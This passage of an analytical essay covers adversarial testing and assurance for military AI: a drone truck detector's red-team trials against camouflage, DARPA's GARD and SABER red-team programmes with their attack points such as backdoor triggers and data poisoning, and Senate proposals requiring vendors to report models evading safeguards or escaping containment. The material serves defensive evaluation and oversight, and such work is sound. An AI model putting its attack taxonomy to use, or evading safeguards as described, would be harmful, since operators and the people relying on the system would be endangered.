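*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), an older study that defeated 13 published defences, describes a better method than testing against a fixed list of known attacks, which would be poor evidence. The attackers read how each defence worked, looked for reasons it might still be vulnerable, and built an attack to exploit them. The invented red teams do the same with the detector, looking for what its training images lack and then trying it outdoors with a real truck.

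Each team tries dozens of methods on about 20 passes each. Wet netting threaded with branches works best, lowering detection to 45%. The most extreme result out of dozens is probably due in part to luck, so the teams test that method again on new days, and detection is 65%. After the same correction for similar days, the lower limit is about 56%, a little above the promised half.

That result doesn't cover methods the teams never thought of, but comparing the two teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many they missed. Suppose one team found eight methods that lower detection below 75%, the other found six, and four were the same. The second team found four of the first team's eight methods, or half. If it also found half of all such methods, there are 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 in total. Together the teams found ten, so about two remain undiscovered.

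Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, though the calculation works better for fish. It assumes that every method is equally easy to discover, but both teams will think of the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. One undiscovered method could also be far better than wet netting. This is the weakest part of the argument, and the margin above one half is a judgment that nobody can derive from the data.

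The assumption that the enemy hasn't altered the training data is almost as weak. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US government pay expert teams to try to compromise AI systems at the leading companies, but says it is unclear how these teams should test for poisoned pretraining data. The army can recheck the labels it added itself, but it has to rely on the vendor's records for the data used to train the original commercial model.

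#### Fallback and expiry

AI models don't reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs, as the National Academies warned the Air Force, so the switch to unaided analysts can't depend on the detector. Instead, the drone's clock, altimeter and position show whether it is within most of the envelope's limits, and the crew checks for smoke and snow.

A new enemy trick could defeat the detector inside its operating envelope without anyone noticing. Analysts therefore watch two hours of video a day without seeing the detector's alerts, then compare what they found with what it detected. For example, this sample might usually contain ten trucks, and Colonel Moreau would suspend the detector if it missed four or more.

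| True detection rate | Chance of suspension on a given day |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3% |
| 75% | 22% |
| 50% | 83% |

The check would quickly reveal a collapse, and would suspend a detector that was working properly only about once every 78 days. A fall to 75% would take four or five days, on average, to trigger a suspension. The check can miss failures, because a truck hidden well enough to fool the detector may also fool the analyst.

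The evidence stops being valid if a daily check fails, if the weights, the camera or the drone's software change in any way, if the vendor reports a relevant flaw, or if intelligence indicates that the enemy has a new way to hide trucks. Giving testers generous access makes the assurance case last longer. Because the red teams already had the weights, the evidence remains valid if the model is stolen.

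#### The analyst's part

The claim allows analysts to use alerts only to decide where to look. To see why, suppose the army plants 100 false alerts in the analysts' queue and they wrongly confirm two. At 1.5 false alerts an hour, this 2% error rate produces one wrong confirmation every 33 hours of flight. But with only 100 planted alerts, the true error rate could plausibly be 6%, which would mean one every 11 hours.

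That is acceptable if a wrong confirmation leads to a second drone flight, but not if it leads to a missile strike. Decoys would add false alerts and leave less time to check each one. A commander in a hurry may still be tempted to fire on a confirmed alert, but this assurance case would not support that. Targeting needs its own assurance case, with evidence about whatever independent check comes before the strike.

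### Programmes that test against an adversary

The best-known American programmes come from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Researchers in DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* (GARD) programme looked for defences that work against broad categories of attack rather than a single attack, and tested them in realistic scenarios. They released a virtual testbed called Armory, a software toolbox, a benchmark dataset and training materials, all available to outsiders. The Pentagon's AI office also received some of the tools before the programme's planned end in fiscal 2024, DARPA official Turek told DefenseScoop (2024).

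These products are useful, but they left a large gap. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's page for a newer programme, *SABER*, concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

SABER aims to build a model red team that combines physical tricks, attacks on AI, hacking and electronic warfare. Its manager, Bastian (2025), set out the plan for prospective contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. The Pentagon already had a sequence of test phases for ordinary cybersecurity but no equivalent for AI. It also lacked adequate tools for this kind of red teaming, tested procedures, a suitable test ground, and an organisation with proper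 guidelines for certifying the teams.

Bastian's presentation marks eight points where an enemy could attack. The enemy can stage scenes for the army's sensors to record, interfere with a sensor, corrupt its data link, or alter the database behind the model. It can also tamper with the model, degrade the live feed, query the model to learn about it, or use a backdoor trigger or a patch. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian says earlier work was "overly focused on the model".

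#### SABER's exercises

The plan has two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow a driverless ground vehicle, and in the other it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. Each exercise has four experiments, so the team can learn from its failures as an enemy would. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the attackers must consider several sensors, such as cameras together with lidar, which measures distance with lasers. They also receive different amounts of information about the system, to show how much each level of access helps.

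The programme scores the red team's effectiveness, R, as:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, put on a common scale, and the three θ values are weights that add up to one. The team's final goal in each exercise is to raise R to 40% above its starting value.

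Suppose the weights are equal and an attack slows the vehicle to 60% of its normal speed, with T at 0.5 and C at 0.4. The three numbers average 0.5, so R is 2. If the team then learns to prepare the same attack with T at 0.25 and C at 0.2, R rises to 2.86 and the team passes its goal, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before.

Rewarding cheap attacks makes sense because an enemy is more likely to use them. But a commander needs to see the three numbers separately, since a cheap attack that slows a vehicle slightly is a different problem from an expensive one that stops it. The presentation also calls 1/R a proxy for security risk, but by the formula, 1/R falls as attacks get better, so a lower value indicates higher risk.

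*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military Aerospace, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems. No results from the exercises are public, so it is too early to say whether this kind of red team finds more than ordinary testers do.

#### European plans

Europe is at an earlier stage, judging from the roadmap by Sofia and colleagues at a German research institute. They want a baseline for adversarial testing by 2027, a way to certify systems incrementally by 2029, and trials with real operators under realistic conditions by 2030. The roadmap is a proposal, not official policy, and the institute has an interest in it because it offers to build demonstrators for this work.

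### Who can do the work

Few people have all the necessary skills. *AI Integrity* observes that ordinary cybersecurity teams can break into networks but usually lack experience attacking machine-learning systems, while machine-learning specialists may not know how a hostile state operates. It proposes a government programme that combines both kinds of expertise, starting with a pilot. SABER likewise plans to form one red team from several contractors. A team for the vehicle detector would also need soldiers who know how to hide trucks.

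DARPA can develop a good way to test AI, but it doesn't routinely test everything the Pentagon buys, so someone else has to use the methods across the department. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that SABER's partners include the Pentagon's operational test office, US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. The test office is best placed to take over, but Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025, the same month that proposals for SABER were due.

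The developers can't simply fill the gap themselves. Richard and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes in July 2026, and that evaluating frontier models remains an open problem even for the companies that build them. Developers also have an interest in passing their own tests.

Outside evaluators need at least as much access as the adversary named in the assurance case. If that adversary may have stolen the weights, a team that can only query the model can't establish what the adversary could do. Vendors have good reasons to guard their weights, but testers could work on the vendor's premises or on a government machine that holds the approved copy. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Cantwell and Rounds called in October for independent testing and federal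 safety standards. Their letter also asked agencies to test whether models can escape the isolated environments meant to contain them.

#### The October Senate bill

Another Senate proposal focuses on what vendors report to the Pentagon. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed in October. The act would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more.

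Those companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and incidents such as sabotage or unauthorised access. They would also have to report cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour.

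These reports would be very useful for expiry conditions, because an owner such as Colonel Moreau can't suspend a detector over a flaw only the vendor knows about. But the seven days would begin only once the company discovered that the problem was material, so it could debate the question internally for a long time first. The reports would also contain only what the vendor had found, so somebody else would still have to look for other flaws.

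The $100 million threshold is a poor measure of danger. A company that sells a $5 million target recogniser could fall below it, while one with a $200 million contract for office software would be covered. A threshold based on the consequences of failure would be harder to write into law, but it would cover the right products.

### Whether this is too slow

The vehicle detector's assurance case takes a lot of labour. If the two red teams have six people each, four weeks of attacks take 48 person-weeks. Forty days of trials with a crew of ten take another 80 if they work five days a week. Supporting a modest claim about one detector in one region therefore takes 128 person-weeks, or about two and a half years of one person's work, not counting data analysis.

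The time testing takes is a more serious problem. Even if the red teams work during the field trial, the 30 days of ordinary passes and ten days of confirmation take about six weeks. By one account, Excalibur lost most of its accuracy in Ukraine in about that time. An enemy that adapts as quickly could make the evidence obsolete by the time testing ends.

Kapusta and colleagues reply that explicit assurance can speed up fielding because developers waste less time when they know exactly what they must show and which approvals they need. Developers can also reuse safety and cybersecurity evidence that the department already requires, and a shared database of common hazards would mean that each programme didn't have to start from scratch. These measures are a good way to reduce delays caused by confusion or duplicated paperwork, but they can't shorten the testing itself, such as a 30-day trial.

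Much of the work still carries over to the next version, including the test site, the trucks, the catalogue of tricks and the analysts' daily check. If the enemy starts using a new kind of net, the army can test it in ten days without repeating the whole trial. New model weights require more testing, because they can change any part of the model's behavior.

#### Matching the effort to the harm

Kapusta and colleagues also insist that the standard is unacceptable risk, since no system is free of risk. A department that follows this principle would demand much less evidence for some uses than for others. It might look like this:

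| Use | Likely result of a failure | Evidence before use |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting supply requests | Wasted time | Vendor's tests, logs and a quick way to restore the old version |
| Summarising captured documents | A misled analyst | Adaptive attacks with planted instructions, and regular checks against the originals |
| Deciding where to send a drone | Wasted flights and missed trucks | An assurance case like the one above |
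| Proposing targets | Wrong strikes | All of that, plus silent running, measured human checks and tests for flaws that could spoil many targets at once |

Most of the Pentagon's use of chatbots would fall in the first row, so the expensive work would apply to relatively few systems. Keeping a system in its row is difficult, because an analyst may start to use a document summary as the basis for a target without approval. Access controls can help, for example by separating the summariser from the targeting database, but they won't stop an analyst from copying a paragraph by hand.

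An army in a hurry can also start with a weaker claim. After the first ten days of the field trial, the testers would have 200 passes. If the detector found 90% of the trucks, the lower limit, after the same correction for similar days, would be about 84%. The army could claim 80%, start using the detector for trucks in plain view, and raise the claim to 85% when the results from the other 20 days arrived.

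The red teams' work is harder to shorten in this way. Testers can calculate how much precision they lose by running 10 days of passes instead of 30. But they have no formula for how much to weaken their claim when the red teams attack for one week instead of four, and so have less time to think of the trick that an enemy will use.
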